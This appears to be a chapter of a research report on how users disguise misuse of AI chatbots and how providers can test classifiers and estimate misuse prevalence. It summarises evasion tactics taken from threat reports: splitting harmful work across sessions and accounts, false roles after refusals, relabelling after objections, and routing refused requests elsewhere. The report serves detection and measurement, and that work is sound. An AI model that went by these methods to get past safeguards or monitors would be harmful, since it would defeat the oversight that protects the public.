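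Others split larger jobs into smaller requests. According to Anthropic, a group in northern Yemen developing guided rockets and missiles spread its work over many Claude sessions so that none revealed the whole intent. The company's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. An Iranian developer of surveillance malware broke projects into individually harmless web-development requests, using free accounts across 16 single-user organisations. Claude refused nine out of ten of the developer's openly malicious requests, but the safeguards worked less consistently on the fragments.

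Almost every programmer splits work into pieces, though, asking for one fix at a time and starting a new conversation when the old one gets long. Even when nobody means to hide anything, software agents divide a job among sub-agents that each see only their own part. The espionage group's system also divided its work this way, and each sub-agent's task looked legitimate by itself.

Even when several accounts each stick to one kind of task, their users may be innocent. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a cluster of Korean-language accounts, many of them active in the same short periods. Each apparently had a single use, such as converting browser extensions or configuring a private network. Accounts used by the staff of a small software company would look much the same. OpenAI also had other evidence, including drafts of phishing emails and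 an overlap with attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions that the security firm Trellix had already described.

To tell the two apart, an analyst has to link related conversations, because reviewers who judge ScopeCreep's conversations one at a time may see only unrelated people fixing bugs. Useful links are code that reappears under another account, shared infrastructure, similar sign-up details, and one account picking up a problem where another left off. The reviewer should then judge the project as a whole and give all its conversations the same label.

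### Only the harmless part of the job

Some users keep the harmful part of their work out of the monitored tool. OpenAI's October report describes Russian-speaking developers who asked ChatGPT for malware and were refused. They then asked for pieces of code with legitimate uses, which OpenAI thinks they assembled into malicious programs elsewhere.

Linking conversations can't fully solve this, because the incriminating step isn't in the log. OpenAI knew what the code was for partly because the developers posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel for Russian-speaking criminals. An analyst with only the log would have seen technical questions from someone whose earlier requests the model had refused. Those refusals are of some use if the analyst keeps them instead of studying only the requests that the model answered.

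This pattern can arise without any intent to disguise. OpenAI observes that the people it bans mostly fit AI into their existing work, and many scammers used ChatGPT for little more than translation. A fraudster who writes his own lies and needs them in good English will ask only for a translation, whether or not he thinks anyone is reading his conversations. Anthropic describes a Kenyan operator who decided on a political message before opening Claude, then had Claude turn it into batches of 50 posts that looked like spontaneous comments. The operator also used the same template to promote shops.

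Figures taken from logs can therefore cover, at best, the misuse that passes through the monitored tool in recognisable form. Published prevalence figures should include this caveat.

### Coded words

Moderated social platforms offer the best evidence on how vocabulary shifts. In *#thyghgapp*, Chancellor, Pater and colleagues (2016) studied 2.5 million Instagram posts from communities that promote eating disorders. Instagram had blocked searches for some of their hashtags and put warnings on others. Users responded with misspelled versions, like the one in the paper's title, and the misspellings became more complex over time. Posts under the altered tags drew more participation and focused more on self-harm. Anyone who counted only the original tags would have missed that part of the community.

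People with nothing to hide also alter words to avoid automated checks. Steen, Yurechko and Klug (2023), in *You Can (Not) Say What You Want*, interviewed 19 TikTok creators who altered words such as "lesbian" because they expected the platform's software to suppress their videos unfairly, though they were guessing at how it worked. So an altered word shows that the writer expects some automated check, but it is very weak evidence of harm.

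Only part of this carries over to AI logs. Other people have to understand a hashtag, so a code spreads through a community and an outsider can learn it. A chatbot user can make up a private term in one conversation and never use it again, because only the chatbot has to interpret it. A classifier that is itself a language model will probably recognise a misspelling that defeats a list of banned words. A search should cover the replies as well as the requests, because a model that interpreted the code well enough to help may well have answered in plain words.

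People in the threat reports disguise misuse by renaming it more often than by using code words. A Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic had Claude score a radio station's staff partly on their politics. When Claude objected to the political weighting, the operator gave the weighting a neutral label and continued. The operators of an election-manipulation service aimed at Malaysia also bargained over wording after refusals. In Anthropic's biology cases, papers on altering a virus emphasised the functions it would lose rather than those it would gain, and a researcher redesigning toxins told Claude to describe the toxins vaguely in progress reports.

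Most official documents also use neutral, vague wording. A researcher may be protecting an unpublished result, or a manager may prefer bland language. The best evidence is an earlier version of the same document. If the label changed after an objection but the content stayed the same, somebody was hiding the content.

Outsiders can also mistake unfamiliar jargon for code. One Chinese intelligence desk used a word that literally means "grab handle" for any fact that could serve as leverage against a religious leader. The word is party jargon, and it helped Anthropic work out whom the desk served.

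### Whom the disguise is meant to fool

None of this shows that the users knew about monitoring. A user may give a false reason to keep the model from refusing, or to mislead people who might later read the log and close the account, and the same sentence could serve both purposes. Even someone who has never heard of log review has a reason to lie to a chatbot that has just refused a request.

In Google's case, the actor met a refusal, tried the competition pretext, got an answer and kept using it. The wish to get past refusals is enough to explain the pretext. In the espionage case, Anthropic calls the group's claimed testing role "social engineering" of the model, and also says the lie let the group go unnoticed long enough to launch the campaign. The lie therefore delayed detection, but we can't tell from this whether the group meant it to.

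A better clue is whether the user did something that could not have helped them get a better answer. If so, it was probably meant for someone other than the model.

| What the user did | Could it win an answer from the model? | Could it mislead people reading the log? | Innocent reason for the same thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a role after a refusal | Yes | Yes | The role is real |
| Started a new conversation for each piece of work | Yes | Only if they read each conversation alone | Tidiness |
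| Opened a new account for each piece | Hardly more than a new conversation would | Yes | None that is common |
| Used a service that stores no text | No | Yes | Confidential business data |

ScopeCreep is the strongest case in the reports by this test. Starting a new conversation would usually have kept the model from connecting one request with the next (unless the account's memory feature was on), so the new accounts and temporary addresses were presumably meant to keep OpenAI from connecting them. The accounts could instead have been a way to get around usage limits and exploit free trials, which Google Threat Intelligence Group has found people doing. That is less likely here because each account was used for only one conversation, fewer than most free allowances permit.

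Anthropic's first biology case includes measures to avoid both monitoring and refusals. A platform serving virologists in countries where Claude is unavailable went through a service with zero data retention, meaning the provider does not keep the text. Anthropic says this was to hide content. It would not have stopped Claude from refusing requests, but the platform's developers also arranged for requests that Claude would refuse to go to a competitor's model. That second arrangement did not hide the requests that still reached Claude.

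Hiding one's location is much weaker evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI do not serve China, and Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so people there who use these services have to disguise their location even if they only want help with homework. One group of Russian freelancers in Anthropic's report used rented servers to reach nine accounts, eight of which they used only for ordinary work and the ninth for work on attack drones.

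In practice the two audiences overlap, because classifiers can block a request during the conversation. The block looks like a refusal to the user and reveals that software is checking. A person who rewords the request after it knows about an automatic filter, but may not know that an employee could read the conversation later.

Across many conversations, timing can help separate false reasons meant for the model from those meant for readers of the log. If a provider releases a model that refuses more often, false reasons meant for the model should become more common, even though users have learned nothing new about monitoring. If an arrest makes the news while the model stays the same, any increase is more likely to be meant for readers of the log. None of the threat reports discussed here compares conversations from before and after such events, so they give no reason to treat a rise in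 false reasons as a reaction to monitoring.

### People who hide from everyone except the chatbot

Many users who plan misuse put their plans into their conversations, which suggests that they don't generally expect anyone to read them. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes accounts, probably run by a private Chinese technology company, that posed as Americans on social media to stir up anger about data centres. The operators had studied how Facebook detects coordinated accounts. They planned backup accounts and kept activities apart so that the platform would not connect them. They then asked ChatGPT to edit work reports that described all of this.

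In one case in OpenAI's June 2025 report, the people behind many fake comments had ChatGPT draft a performance review that described in detail how they had set up and run the operation. People working for three Iranian propaganda operations registered with Claude using foreign phone numbers, but then repeatedly named their institutions and their own roles in conversation. An Iranian group that posed as a student pasted in a script containing its control server's address and the encryption key, which helped Google disrupt its campaign. Workers at a scam centre, probably in Myanmar, used ChatGPT to assign desks and dormitory beds, and some asked about the penalties for online fraud.

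Some of these people may not have considered that the chatbot's provider could read their conversations. They may have treated it as office software, much as the Korean account-sharers in the previous section worried about a sister but forgot about the provider. Others perhaps knew and didn't care, since a company in California can close the account of an official in Tehran but can't easily have them arrested. The logs fit both explanations. Trying to hide misuse from one observer is poor evidence of trying to hide it from another. Scammers in Cambodia told ChatGPT to leave out long dashes because readers associated them with AI. OpenAI could read that instruction, so it must have been meant to fool the victims or the platforms where the text would appear.

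### Who gets into a threat report

Detected cases over-represent careless offenders, just as they over-represent people who don't know about the monitoring. Suppose 100 offenders disguise everything and 100 disguise nothing, and a provider finds 5 of the first group and 50 of the second. Careless offenders would make up 91 per cent of the 55 cases it could write about, but only half of all offenders. The performance reviews and pasted keys therefore show that some offenders ignore the monitoring, but not that most do.

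The choice of cases for publication probably creates the opposite bias. A company that publishes its most notable and novel cases will favour ingenious misuse over common, clumsy requests for phishing emails. Since neither this bias nor the one towards careless offenders has been measured, readers can't reliably infer the mix of offenders from the mix of cases in a report.

Reports would be more useful if companies always explained how they found each case. Anthropic's 2026 report covers nine influence operations, two of which were found through outside tips, one from investigators who track the Wagner Group and the other from OpenAI. Such tips can lead to people whom the provider's own detection may have missed. If Anthropic published whether its classifiers had already flagged those accounts, and which disguises had got past them, readers could learn what the classifiers miss, which they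 can't learn from cases the classifiers caught.

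## Testing a classifier against users who adapt to it

A provider usually tests a misuse classifier by running it on past conversations that reviewers have labelled, then counting its mistakes. Users wrote those conversations before they had any reason to adapt to this classifier. Once it starts blocking requests or getting people banned, some users reword their requests, and the conversations it classifies no longer resemble the ones in the test.

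Spam filters faced this problem long before chatbots did. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) trained a filter to recognise spam by its words. It missed 94 of the 481 spam emails in one collection. When they simulated a spammer who could add up to 20 words typical of legitimate email to each message, the filter missed all 481. A second filter, designed to account for such changes, missed 93.

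Both results are extreme because the simulated spammer knew exactly how the first filter worked, and the second filter had equally good information about the spammer. Still, the first filter would have scored fairly well in a test on the original emails, but it was useless against a spammer who understood it.

### The model of strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the problem as a game between two players. The first publishes a classifier, and the second, after seeing it, may spend resources to change what it measures and get a better result. The first player wins if the classifier gives the changed input the correct label for the original. In the paper's example, a school admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success, so parents fill the attic with books nobody reads.

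The second player makes a change only if the gain outweighs the drawbacks. For someone misusing a chatbot, the drawback may be the effort of rewording or a worse answer. Hardt and colleagues describe a spammer whose message contains a link to malware. Removing the link would help the message get past a filter but would make the message pointless.

In a worked example with invented starting scores, a classifier scores each conversation from 0 to 1 and flags scores of 0.5 or more. Avoiding a flag adds 1 to the user's utility, and lowering the score subtracts 4 per unit. Users therefore benefit from evading the classifier only if they need to lower their score by less than 0.25, so every offender who starts between 0.5 and 0.75 moves to just below 0.5.

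| Starting score | Misuse | Harmless use |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 5 | 9,000 |
| 0.25 to just under 0.5 | 15 | 800 |
| 0.5 to just under 0.75 | 50 | 150 |
| 0.75 or more | 30 | 50 |

If harmless users don't adjust, because they don't expect any trouble, the classifier performs as follows.

| Situation | Misuse flagged (of 100) | Harmless use flagged (of 10,000) | Share of flags that are correct |
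|---|---|---|---|
| Line at 0.5, nobody adapts | 80 | 200 | 29% |
| Line at 0.5, offenders adapt | 30 | 200 | 13% |
| Line at 0.25, offenders adapt | 80 | 1,000 | 7% |

A test on old conversations gives the results in the first row, but the second row shows how the classifier performs now. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 brings sensitivity back to 80 per cent, because an offender whose score starts at 0.5 or above would need more than 1 unit of effort to get under it and doesn't try. But the lower threshold also flags the 800 harmless conversations that score between 0.25 and 0.5.

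If those 800 users reworded their questions too, they would all pass, and the flags would go back to 80 and 200. The classifier would appear to work as well as before, but only because harmless users had done extra work. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) calls this the social burden, the average cost to people who deserve to pass of doing what is needed to pass. If scores are spread evenly within each band, moving the line from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the burden in the example from 0.015 to 0.075 per harmless user.

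Milli and colleagues study classifiers under the assumption that everyone adapts when the benefit outweighs the effort. They prove that, for a broad class of assumptions about that effort, any classifier more accurate than the one that ignores adaptation also puts a greater burden on honest people. They also show that the burden can fall more heavily on disadvantaged groups. A misuse classifier would presumably burden people whose honest work sounds alarming, such as nurses asking about overdoses, and some of them may stop asking.

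*Reflex-Guard* (2026) describes a classifier that places each prompt on a map of meanings, where a false research or teaching purpose moves a harmful request into the space between the harmful and harmless clusters. With the threshold set at 0.25, one version wrongly flags 5.4 per cent of harmless prompts. At the small service described in the first section, that rate would produce about 5,400 false alarms a month, rather than the 240 assumed there.

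#### How far the theory carries over

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 short reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and they had somewhat misjudged how hard it was for spammers to change their reviews. But they chose how hard each change would be and simulated the gaming, so no real spammers responded to the classifier.

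Misuse classifiers are also harder to analyse. *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) points out that research has concentrated on linear classifiers. These add up weighted features, so a formula gives the user's best response to the classifier. Nobody has such a formula for a language model that classifies conversations. Real people may not choose the best response anyway, and *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) argues that psychological biases systematically lead them away from it.

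A provider also can't expect to calculate the ideal classifier. Hardt and colleagues proved that even approximating it is computationally intractable without restrictive assumptions about how hard it is for users to change what the classifier sees. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that even finding a classifier that beats all its close variants is intractable. The model can help predict what may go wrong, but a provider has to test its own classifier on disguised misuse to find out how well it works.

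### Checks and random choice

Moving the line isn't the only possible response. A claim to be an authorised security tester is informative when honest people make it, but it is easy to fake, so a classifier on its own has to give it little weight. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add spot checks to the model. Faking then costs

cost of the fake + chance of detection × loss if caught

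In their example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or fake a statement of assets at a cost of 0.2, and loses a further 2 if caught faking. If the lender checks 5 per cent of statements, faking costs 0.3 on average, so the applicant fakes the statement. If it checks 40 per cent, faking costs 1.0 on average, so the applicant earns the credential.

In the worked example above, an offender who starts at 0.6 gives up 0.4 to get under the line and is left with a gain of 0.6. A 10 per cent chance of losing something worth 6 would cancel that gain. But people who open a new account for every request have little to lose, so checks should work better against established customers. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also find that welfare is highest when there is only just enough checking to deter faking, because checks sometimes accuse honest people. A provider that checks claims should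 test the classifier and the checks together, since a disguise that gets past the classifier may still fail when someone asks for proof.

Another idea is to pick a classifier at random for each decision, so that users can't tailor their wording to a particular one. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) proves that the best random mixture is never worse than the best single classifier. In one artificial example, the mixture cuts the error rate from 61 to 50 per cent. Hiding a single classifier can work even better, but the advantage disappears once users pool a few observations.

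Choosing a classifier at random may not help much with chatbots, because a user can send the request again, whereas a loan applicant gets one decision. If a disguise fools one of two equally likely classifiers, it will take two attempts on average to get through. Testers should therefore allow several attempts per case and report how many they allowed.

### Building the test set

Testers should build the disguised cases from conversations that reviewers have confirmed as misuse, rewriting each with the disguises in the previous section, such as false reasons and neutral labels. They should then check that the rewritten request still gets a useful answer. If it doesn't, the disguise has failed even if the classifier misses the request, and counting that miss against the classifier would make it look worse than it is.

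Each disguised case also needs a matched innocent one with the same topic, length and stated reason, but where the reason is true. For example, in 100 such pairs, one classifier might flag 70 of the disguised cases and 65 of the innocent ones, while another flags 55 and 10. The first is mostly reacting to the stated reason and barely distinguishes disguised cases from innocent ones, but it would look better than the second if both were tested only on disguised cases.

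Some pairs will be identical word for word, such as two requests to fix the same piece of code, so testers have to include other conversations from the account.

The public test set XSTest measures how often a classifier makes a related error by flagging innocent prompts that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. The classifier described in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) wrongly flags 4.80 per cent of these prompts. A provider also needs paired test cases to check whether a classifier flags innocent prompts because they include an excuse.

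A provider's own logs are another source of test cases. In *Clio*, Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) used Anthropic's tool for grouping similar conversations to look for mistakes by the company's classifiers. They had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5, then looked for groups where the ratings disagreed with the classifiers' flags. The classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers' CVs, security-related programming questions, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 31 per cent of conversations in a group devoted to unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. This method finds candidates for a test set with little effort, but it will miss disguises that fool both Claude and the classifiers.

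#### Plain and disguised misuse need separate figures

*Reflect-Guard* (2026) shows how much a single figure can leave out about a classifier's performance. Its baseline classifier caught 51.3 per cent of disguised harmful prompts, while a version trained to reason about each prompt before classifying it caught 92.1 per cent. Across all harmful prompts, the gain was 20 percentage points, about half as large. Precision fell by 9.8 points.

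Overall sensitivity depends on the mix of plain and disguised cases. If *d* is the share of misuse that is disguised, then

overall sensitivity = (1 − *d*) × sensitivity to plain misuse + *d* × sensitivity to disguised misuse

A classifier that catches 90 per cent of plain misuse and 30 per cent of disguised misuse has an overall sensitivity of 78 per cent when a fifth of misuse is disguised, and 42 per cent when four fifths is. If a provider publishes only the overall figure, that figure reflects the share of disguised misuse in its test set as much as the quality of its classifier.

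The test cases should also be new. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten publicly available classifiers on published prompts and on 145 new ones, many of which presented harmful requests as research or business. Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the best overall result, judged 91.0 per cent of the published prompts correctly but only 33.8 per cent of the new ones.

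Young suspects that the published prompts were in the classifiers' training data. But the new prompts also used different disguises, which may have been harder to detect. To separate the two explanations, testers could write new plain cases as well as new disguised ones. If a classifier does well on the new plain cases but badly on the new disguised ones, the disguises are the problem.

Young recommends judging classifiers mainly by how little their performance drops on new prompts. The smallest drop was 6.5 points, for Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. This measure is risky on its own, because a classifier that missed nearly everything in both old and new prompts would also show a very small drop.

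When providers compare two classifiers, they should set both to the same rate of false alarms, since any classifier can catch more by flagging more. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. With false alarms limited to 5 per cent of harmless sessions, it caught 93.1 per cent of harmful passages, while a language model that read the text caught 72.7 per cent. The examples came from automated attack simulations and outside suppliers, so neither figure measures performance against real users who have adapted to the monitor.

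Small test sets can't reliably detect small differences in sensitivity. With 100 disguised cases and a sensitivity of around 50 per cent, the margin of error is about 10 points either way, so a rise from 50 to 55 per cent could easily be due to chance.

### Scores bunched below the line

Adaptation may also be visible in the distribution of scores. In the model, as Milli and colleagues explain, nobody makes the effort to lower a score further than needed to get under the threshold. The 50 offenders in the example who lower their scores should therefore all end up just under 0.5. If the other 815 conversations between 0.25 and 0.5 are spread evenly, each slice 0.01 wide will hold about 33 of them. The top slice will also hold the 50 offenders' conversations, for a total of about 83. Its excess over the other slices is an estimate of how many conversations moved.

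In practice, scores will bunch less neatly below the threshold. Users don't see their scores, so they reword a blocked request until it gets through, and the successful versions land at various distances below the threshold. A classifier that marks the log without blocking anything gives users no feedback and should produce little bunching. A good pretext might also lower a score from 0.7 to 0.1, far below the threshold. The absence of bunching is therefore weak evidence that nobody is disguising their requests.

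A bunch can also form without users adapting, because a language model asked for a score may favour round numbers such as 0.4. Analysts can check this by scoring conversations from before the classifier came into use, since a bunch there can't be a reaction to it. They can also check whether the bunch moves when the provider changes the threshold. If the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.4, a bunch caused by users should reappear just under 0.4 as they adjust, whereas one caused by rounding will stay at 0.4.

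A genuine cluster will include some harmless users who reworded a question after being wrongly blocked, so reviewers need to read a sample before anyone counts the excess as misuse.

### Messages, accounts and networks

The classifier in *GLiGuard* (2026) reads one message at a time, and some of the prompts it misses are harmful only given the rest of the conversation. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends looking for near-copies of requests the system has already refused, which requires comparing a user's messages with each other.

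Combining messages by account can greatly raise sensitivity. If a classifier catches one in ten disguised messages and its misses are independent, it has a 98.5 per cent chance of flagging at least one of 40 such messages. In practice the misses won't be independent, because a disguise that works once will probably work again.

The same arithmetic applies to harmless users. If the classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, a harmless user who sends 1,000 messages has a 63 per cent chance of at least one flag. A rule that treats any flagged account as suspicious would mostly pick out heavy users, so the harmless accounts in a test should be as active as the accounts that misuse the system.

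Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, propose a different way to combine conversations. Experts first list the components that a harmful project would need. Software then adds any of these components that a conversation produces to a list for that user, and flags the user when the list contains enough of them. Giving a false reason for a request helps less here, because the software looks at what the user obtained. Harmless conversations in between don't hide the pattern either, since nothing comes off the list. For the same reason, a security instructor who uses the service for years may slowly collect every component of an attack and be flagged.

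Isak and Dressman assume that each user keeps to one account. That assumption does not hold for the malware developer in the previous section, who changed accounts after every conversation. Nor does it hold for a network of automated accounts that Anthropic discovered in late September 2024, which was using Claude to generate spam meant to manipulate search engines. According to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), "no individual conversation violated our Usage Policy".

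The accounts had requested search keywords, as a marketing department might. Clio, which compares conversations by meaning, put these requests into one large group of requests from many accounts about the same topic. Tamkin and colleagues report that staff then investigated the accounts, concluded that they were coordinated and removed them. Searching for identical text might have missed them, because several of the networks that Clio found varied their wording enough to get past simple matching.

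If reviewers had labelled these conversations one at a time for a test set, they would have marked every one harmless, and a classifier that missed the whole network would have received a perfect score. The network has to be a single test case, matched with a group of innocent users who behave similarly.

| What the software judges | Misuse it can catch | Misuse it misses | Innocent match for the test |
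|---|---|---|---|
| One message | An openly harmful request | Harm that depends on other messages | The same words or excuse, used honestly |
| One account | A project spread over many conversations | A project spread over many accounts | An equally active professional in the same field |
| Many accounts | Coordinated use of similar requests | A single rare request | A class of students with the same assignment |

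Providers need all three kinds of detection. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio finds only patterns that appear across many conversations, so it could miss a single example of extreme misuse. It also can't prove that a pattern is absent. Anthropic doesn't ban users just for appearing in a suspicious group, because the group may include innocent users.

### Testing again after every change

A provider that finds a weakness usually retrains the classifier on newer conversations, and users may then adapt to the new version. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies predictions that change what they predict. A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case in which people respond to get a better result. The general model can also cover harmless users who stop asking about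 a subject because the classifier keeps flagging it.

Perdomo and colleagues show that repeated retraining settles on a stable classifier if the data change only mildly in response to changes in the classifier and the measure of error has certain mathematical properties. Otherwise it may never settle. Even when it does, the resulting classifier is only the best one for the conversations users produce in response to it, and a different classifier might lead to conversations that are easier to judge.

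When Dalvi and colleagues let their spammer and filter take turns adapting to each other, the filter's performance swung back and forth between two levels. The spammer added words typical of honest mail until the filter learned to associate them with spam. The spammer then dropped those words, the filter stopped associating them with spam, and the spammer could use them again. A test set should therefore keep old evasion tactics after users have abandoned them, because a retrained classifier may no longer detect them.

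Logs used for retraining may also include misuse that the old classifier missed, labelled as harmless. Training on these cases would teach the new classifier to accept the disguises that worked. Reviewers should search for such cases before each round of training.

The provider should run the full test as soon as it changes the classifier, the line or the rules, and again some weeks later with any new disguises that investigators have found. It should also repeat the test from time to time even if it has changed nothing. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020) points out that different groups learn about a classifier and adapt to it at different speeds, so the conversations may keep shifting long after its release. A published sensitivity figure needs a date and a classifier version, or readers can't tell whether it describes users before or after they adapted.

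## Estimating how common misuse is when some is hidden

A provider that has tested its classifier knows roughly how often it misses misuse and how often it flags harmless use. The provider can use these error rates to estimate the prevalence of misuse from the share of conversations flagged, as epidemiologists do when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect blood test. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) gives the standard formula. The formula works if the error rates hold for the conversations it is applied to, but the measured miss rate can be badly wrong when users disguise misuse.

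### The Rogan–Gladen correction

A classifier catches some of the misuse and wrongly flags some of the harmless use, so

flag rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

Collecting the terms that contain prevalence gives

flag rate = prevalence × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

prevalence = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

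The numerator subtracts the false alarms from the flag rate, and the denominator scales up the remainder to allow for missed cases. For the small service in the first section, the formula recovers the true rate of 0.2 per cent from the flag rate of 0.4 per cent. The formula is undefined when sensitivity equals 1 − specificity because, as Edwards, Zivich and colleagues explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (2026), such a test is as likely to be positive for a healthy person as for a sick one.

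Correcting for errors can lower an estimate as well as raise it. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a language model labelled 12.8 per cent of 2,977 British police incident logs as showing evidence of substance misuse. People then checked some of its decisions, and a simulation based on the errors they found lowered the estimate to 5.0 per cent.

A hypothetical service has 1,000,000 conversations a month, of which 2,000 are misuse. Its classifier catches 90 per cent of plain misuse and 20 per cent of disguised misuse, with a specificity of 99.9 per cent. The provider has tested the classifier only on plain cases, so it uses 90 per cent as the sensitivity in the formula. The disguised share of misuse rises from 50 per cent in the first month to 80 per cent in the second, after users have learned about the monitoring.

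| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Plain misuse | 1,000 | 400 |
| Disguised misuse | 1,000 | 1,600 |
| Misuse flagged | 1,100 | 680 |
| Harmless use flagged | 998 | 998 |
| All flags | 2,098 | 1,678 |
| Estimated misuse, assuming 90% sensitivity | 1,221 | 754 |

For the first month, the calculation is (0.002098 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1), or about 0.00122. This estimate is nearly 800 cases too low. The raw count of 2,098 flags is much closer to the true number, but only because the 998 false alarms happen to roughly offset the 900 missed cases.

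The second month is worse for anyone trying to judge the effect of a monitoring notice, because the estimate falls by 38 per cent while the amount of misuse stays the same.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, work out how large this kind of error is. If specificity is right and only sensitivity is wrong, their result reduces to

error = prevalence × (true sensitivity − assumed sensitivity) / (assumed sensitivity + specificity − 1)

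In the first month the true sensitivity is 55 per cent, halfway between 90 and 20, so the error is −0.00078, or 779 conversations too few. Ameur and colleagues studied programs that judge whether AI agents have completed a task. The same problem arises there even when no one hides anything. They cite an earlier analysis of three such programs, whose sensitivity was 84 to 88 per cent on the shortest third of the agents' records and 18 to 48 per cent on the longest third.

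A measure that gets the level of misuse wrong can still get the trend right, as providers sometimes argue when defending a doubtful measure, but only if its sensitivity stays the same. If misuse in the example had risen to 2,400 in the second month and four fifths of it had been disguised, the estimate would have been 905, so a 20 per cent rise would have looked like a 26 per cent fall.

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) points out that for rare violations, false alarms raise the measured rate more than missed cases lower it. Pinterest, the image-sharing site, therefore treats a sudden rise as suspect until staff have checked it. After a monitoring notice or a well-publicised arrest, a provider has just as much reason to check a sudden fall.

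### Reporting a range

The flag rate depends on two unknowns, prevalence and sensitivity (three if specificity is also uncertain). Many combinations of these values fit the same flag rate, and collecting more flags only makes that rate more precise. A provider that doesn't know how much misuse is disguised can report estimates of prevalence under different assumptions about how much is.

| Assumed share of misuse that is disguised | Resulting sensitivity | Estimate, first month | Estimate, second month |
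|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 1,221 | 754 |
| A quarter | 72.5% | 1,517 | 936 |
| Half | 55% | 2,000 | 1,235 |
| Three quarters | 37.5% | 2,936 | 1,813 |
| All | 20% | 5,518 | 3,407 |

Every row shows the same fall of 38 per cent, so choosing a more cautious sensitivity and keeping it fixed does not make the trend reliable. A fair comparison uses the full range of each column. The two ranges overlap from 1,221 to 3,407, so misuse may have fallen, stayed level or risen.

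The top of the range depends on the lowest plausible sensitivity. The provider's figure of 20 per cent would come from a test on disguised cases, and the true figure could be lower if real users disguise their misuse better than the testers did. At 5 per cent, the first month's estimate would be about 22,400. The upper limit means very little without a reason for the lowest sensitivity used.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, give a real example from a chatbot that takes food and drink orders, though they looked for faults in its service, not misuse by its customers. They estimate that if an automated check with a sensitivity of 18 to 22 per cent reports faults in 10 per cent of conversations, the true figure is between 29 and 56 per cent, depending on specificity. They call this only a rough illustration, partly because they measured sensitivity by counting recurring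 types of fault, while the flag rate counts conversations. A provider would make the same mistake if it measured sensitivity on accounts and applied it to messages.

In one batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged nothing, but a reviewer confirmed 23 distinct faults. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the true rate can't be inferred from a flag rate of zero, because the correction has nothing to scale up. That is true in their case because the check may have been unable to detect those faults. But if a provider knew that its classifier caught at least a fifth of all misuse, zero flags in a million conversations would be strong evidence that they contained almost no misuse.

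#### Specificity matters too

With sensitivity held at 90 per cent, the estimate from the first month's 2,098 flags is 2,220 if specificity is 99.99 per cent, 1,221 if it is 99.9 per cent and 109 if it is 99.8 per cent. Below about 99.79 per cent the estimate is negative, so a specificity that low is incompatible with the flag rate. Edwards and colleagues advise leaving incompatible values out of a range.

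Measuring specificity this precisely takes many harmless cases. Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to HIV tests on 225 pregnant women in East Africa, of whom 5.3 per cent tested positive. It cuts the estimate to 2.4 per cent, but with a standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the truth) of 3.7 percentage points, mostly because specificity was measured on only 32 people without HIV. A survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara, California, had a similar problem with 371 negative samples. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test* (2020) reports that all but one of the methods for analysing that survey gave a range that included zero. The survey team had to find 2,953 more samples.

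For the invented service, measuring specificity to within 0.01 percentage points would take about 380,000 conversations that reviewers had confirmed as harmless. It is much easier to review the 2,098 flags and find that 1,100 are real. Specificity then drops out, and

prevalence = share of conversations that are confirmed misuse / sensitivity

Dividing 1,100 by 0.55 gives 2,000, and dividing it by 0.9 gives 1,222. The provider can do this calculation if it knows the sensitivity, but someone outside the company who sees only the flag rate cannot.

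### Reading conversations at random

In a random audit, reviewers read a random sample of all conversations, whether or not the classifier flagged them, and count the cases of misuse. If they read 5,000 conversations and find 10 cases, the estimated rate is 0.20 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.10 to 0.37 per cent, or 1,000 to 3,700 cases per million conversations.

The interval is wide because it depends on only 10 cases. To narrow it to roughly 10% either side of the estimate, reviewers would have to read about 190,000 conversations. An audit of 5,000 is also too small to show whether a notice worked, since a fall from 10 cases one month to 5 the next could easily be chance.

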